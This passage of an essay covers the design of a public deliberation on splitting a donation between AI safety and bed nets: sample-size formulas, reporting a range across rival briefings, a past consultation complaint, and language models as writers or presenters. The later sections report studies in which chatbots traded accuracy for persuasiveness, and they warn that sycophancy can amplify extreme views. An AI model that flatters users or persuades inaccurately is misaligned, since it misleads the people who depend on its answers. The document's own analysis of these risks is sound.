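n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.5 and 0.6. With 1.96, two equally persuasive briefings would appear to differ only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The expression in square brackets measures how much individual answers vary, and comes to 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49. The squared difference between the shares is 0.1², or 0.01. Since (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84, the result is 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 384. A slightly more exact formula gives just under 390.

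That is enough if people watch a film alone and answer alone. People who discuss it in a group influence one another and hear the same moderator, so 15 members of one group provide less information than 15 strangers. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intra-group correlation, which is 0 if members are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all give the same answer. The organisers have to multiply the sample by

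1 + (group size − 1) × intra-group correlation

With groups of 15 and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 14 × 0.05 = 1.7, and the donor needs about 660 people per version. The correlation makes a large difference:

| Intra-group correlation | Multiplier | People per version | Groups per version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 390 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 1.14 | 445 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 1.70 | 660 | 44 |
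| 0.10 | 2.40 | 940 | 63 |

Nobody knows the right figure for a discussion of AI in a low-income country. The Tanzanian groups differed from each other no more than expected by chance, which suggests a low figure, but in São Tomé the leader's identity mattered a great deal. If the figure is 0.05, comparing two versions takes 1,320 people in 88 groups, more than three times as many as attended the event in Tanzania. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 50% versus 55%, would take about 2,650 people per version.

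Asking for an amount instead of a yes or no would save money. Suppose individual answers to "How much should go to AI safety?" have a standard deviation of $3 million. Detecting a $1 million difference between the two versions' average answers takes 2 × 7.84 × (3 ÷ 1)², or about 141 people per version. The same multiplier raises that to about 240 people, or 16 groups, per version. The $3 million is a guess, which a small pilot could replace with an estimate.

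The formula works only if the groups are separate, which they aren't in a plenary session. If all the groups that saw one version question the same two experts, a witty answer or a bad interpreter affects them all, and no multiplier corrects for it. The organisers could hold several small events for each version, with different experts from a list chosen by that version's team. They should also rotate moderators between versions, so that one version doesn't always get the best moderator. Testing the films alone would be cheaper, but the Tanzanian film had little effect until people could discuss it and question experts, so comparing only the films might miss most of the bias.

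Random assignment can't show which briefing is biased. If the concerned team's version produces more support for AI safety, that team may have exaggerated the danger, or the sceptics may have played it down. Similar results don't prove that both briefings are fair, either. If both teams assumed that $10 million of research will reduce the risk, they would mislead their participants equally, and the comparison would show no difference. A third team of people who doubt that assumption, perhaps economists who evaluate grants, would be worth its cost.

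The true difference may also be larger than the measured one. If 52% support AI safety after one version and 54% after the other, with 660 people in each group, true support could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points higher after the first version to 9 points higher after the second. The donor should report that interval instead of claiming that the briefings had no effect.

### Reporting a range across briefings

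Suppose 240 people see each version. Those who see the concerned team's briefing give AI safety an average of $4.2 million, while those who see the sceptics' briefing give it $2.6 million. The margin of error is about $0.5 million for each average and about $0.7 million for the $1.6 million gap between them, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The donor could publish the range rather than its midpoint, $3.4 million: "People gave AI safety between $2.6 million and $4.2 million on average, depending on who wrote the briefing. Each figure could be off by about half a million dollars because we asked only some of the population." Nobody saw a midpoint briefing, and adding a second concerned team would raise the average without any change in what people think.

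This range also helps the donor decide how to allocate the money. Under both briefings, the average participant gave at least $2.6 million to AI safety and at least $5.8 million to nets. The donor can allocate that $8.4 million as the participants did. How they allocated the remaining $1.6 million depended on the briefing, so the donor has to allocate it by some other means and should say so publicly. If 46% of participants favour a yes-or-no proposal after one briefing and 58% favour it after the other, the honest result to report is that neither side had a majority under both briefings.

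A third reasonable briefing could fall outside the range set by the first two. Teams may also write more one-sidedly if they know that someone will compare their results, which would make the range too wide. Putting both texts through camp approval and the ideological Turing test first would reduce this problem. The donor should decide in advance how large a gap counts as a disagreement, because after seeing the results they will be inclined to dismiss an unwelcome gap as noise.

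### Complaints after the event

Faults sometimes emerge only when somebody complains. Greenpeace challenged the British government's consultation on new nuclear power stations in court, and in February 2007 the High Court in London ruled that the consultation was seriously flawed. The government consulted again that year, and in September about 1,000 members of the public attended day-long events around the country, run by the company Opinion Leader Research. Greenpeace and other environmental groups had already withdrawn from the new consultation, which they thought was slanted towards nuclear power.

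Greenpeace then complained about the events to the Market Research Standards Board, which enforces the British research industry's code of conduct. In January 2008 the government announced its support for new nuclear stations. The board upheld the complaint later that year. It found that some of the information was inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced, which created a real risk of leading participants towards a particular answer. The board has no authority over ministers, however, and the policy stood.

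The ruling established that the government's materials could have biased participants' answers, but not that they did. All the participants had seen the materials, so no comparison group could show what they would have said after a fairer briefing. Greenpeace had long opposed nuclear power, which gave it both a motive to complain and the knowledge to see what was wrong.

The donor can easily do better by holding the money for three months after publishing the briefing, the recordings and the results. Before the event, the donor should name someone outside the project who can rule on complaints and order a remedy. If a complaint succeeds, interviewers could phone participants again, read the correction to a random half, and ask everyone how they would now divide the money. A large gap between the two halves' answers would mean the error mattered.

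### Language models as writers

A language model could draft a briefing in seconds and produce as many versions as needed, and it has no salary that depends on AI safety or on nets. But if an AI company's model describes the dangers of AI, the company has an interest in the description, just as a tobacco company would in a leaflet about smoking. As with the company's employees, nobody can tell which way that interest would bias the briefing. A slant can arise without any order to the model, because the company chooses the training data and decides which answers to reward, and participants can't inspect either.

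Comparing models from rival companies would catch some slants, but not one that comes from an interest the companies share.

The evidence on whether models are even-handed is mixed. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system for finding common ground. People submit written opinions, one model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system then counts the predicted rankings as votes to choose a winner. Participants endorsed the winning statements more than statements by human mediators. The first statements represented majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but after a round of written criticism the system gave the minority too much weight.

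Such a system could help the briefer draft a statement of the common ground between the AI camps. It would be less suited to the rest of the briefing, where participants need to see disagreements clearly, because a statement everyone can endorse may blur them. Tessler and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, accept that a model's opacity can undermine the legitimacy of what it writes. They want designers to build fairness into the system and then keep checking for it.

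Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, favour using AI to help large numbers of people deliberate, but they warn that language models lean towards Western cultural values. A model could therefore misjudge the tone for Malawi, just as a briefer from London might. Models may also put people in the wrong camp, as they did when N8 Programs asked them about two risk-concerned writers. A model's draft should go through the same tests as anyone else's, and the briefing's funding statement should disclose the interest of the model's makers. Models would be safer to use for smaller jobs, such as finding ambiguous words or producing a rough back-translation for a human translator to correct.

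### Language models as presenters

A chatbot that answers participants' questions is harder to test than a written text because each participant gets a different briefing, and no camp can approve thousands of conversations in advance. The organisers could save every conversation and give a random sample of 200 to the people who check the experts' recorded answers.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with 19 language models about political issues. The models shifted opinions, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An organiser who chose a chatbot because participants found it convincing might therefore choose an inaccurate one.

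Enríquez and colleagues warn that sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear, can amplify extreme views. A chatbot might encourage one participant's enthusiasm for nets and another's fear of AI, leaving the average allocation almost unchanged. To detect this, the organisers should compare the spread of answers, as well as the average, between participants who questioned a chatbot and those who questioned a human.

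One experiment addressed a question very close to the donor's. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans helped divide budgets among AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion with four AI agents, by letting an agent speak for them, and by giving their views to a single AI that then decided. After people joined the discussion themselves, their own preferred allocations changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points. There was no comparison group without a discussion, so nobody can say how much of that change came from persuasion and how much from people answering carelessly or changing their minds unprompted.

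In a separate part of the study, with simulated people, agents built on one company's model had more influence over the final budget than agents built on the other companies' models, so the briefer's choice of model may also matter. The authors were all affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a Google model wrote the budgets in the experiment with real participants. The study gives no sign that this slanted the results, but it wasn't designed to test for that. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system, and most preferred to take part themselves rather than have an agent do it.

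Distrust of AI can bias the result before the briefing begins. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 experiment in which 1,850 Germans saw descriptions of tasks in a public deliberation, such as summarising arguments. The descriptions randomly varied whether a human or an AI would do the tasks. When it was an AI, people were less willing to take part, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and expected the discussion to be worse, by about 0.22. The reluctance was greater among those who thought AI was risky and nearly absent among those who saw little risk in it.

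These differences are modest, concern a hypothetical invitation, and may be smaller in a country where few people have an opinion about AI. But they matter for a project about AI risk, because an AI-run event could put off the people most worried about AI, which would lower support for AI safety among those who attend. The organisers could check for this by telling a random half of invitees that a human will lead the discussion and the other half that an AI will, then comparing who accepts, though it would be simpler to use a human.
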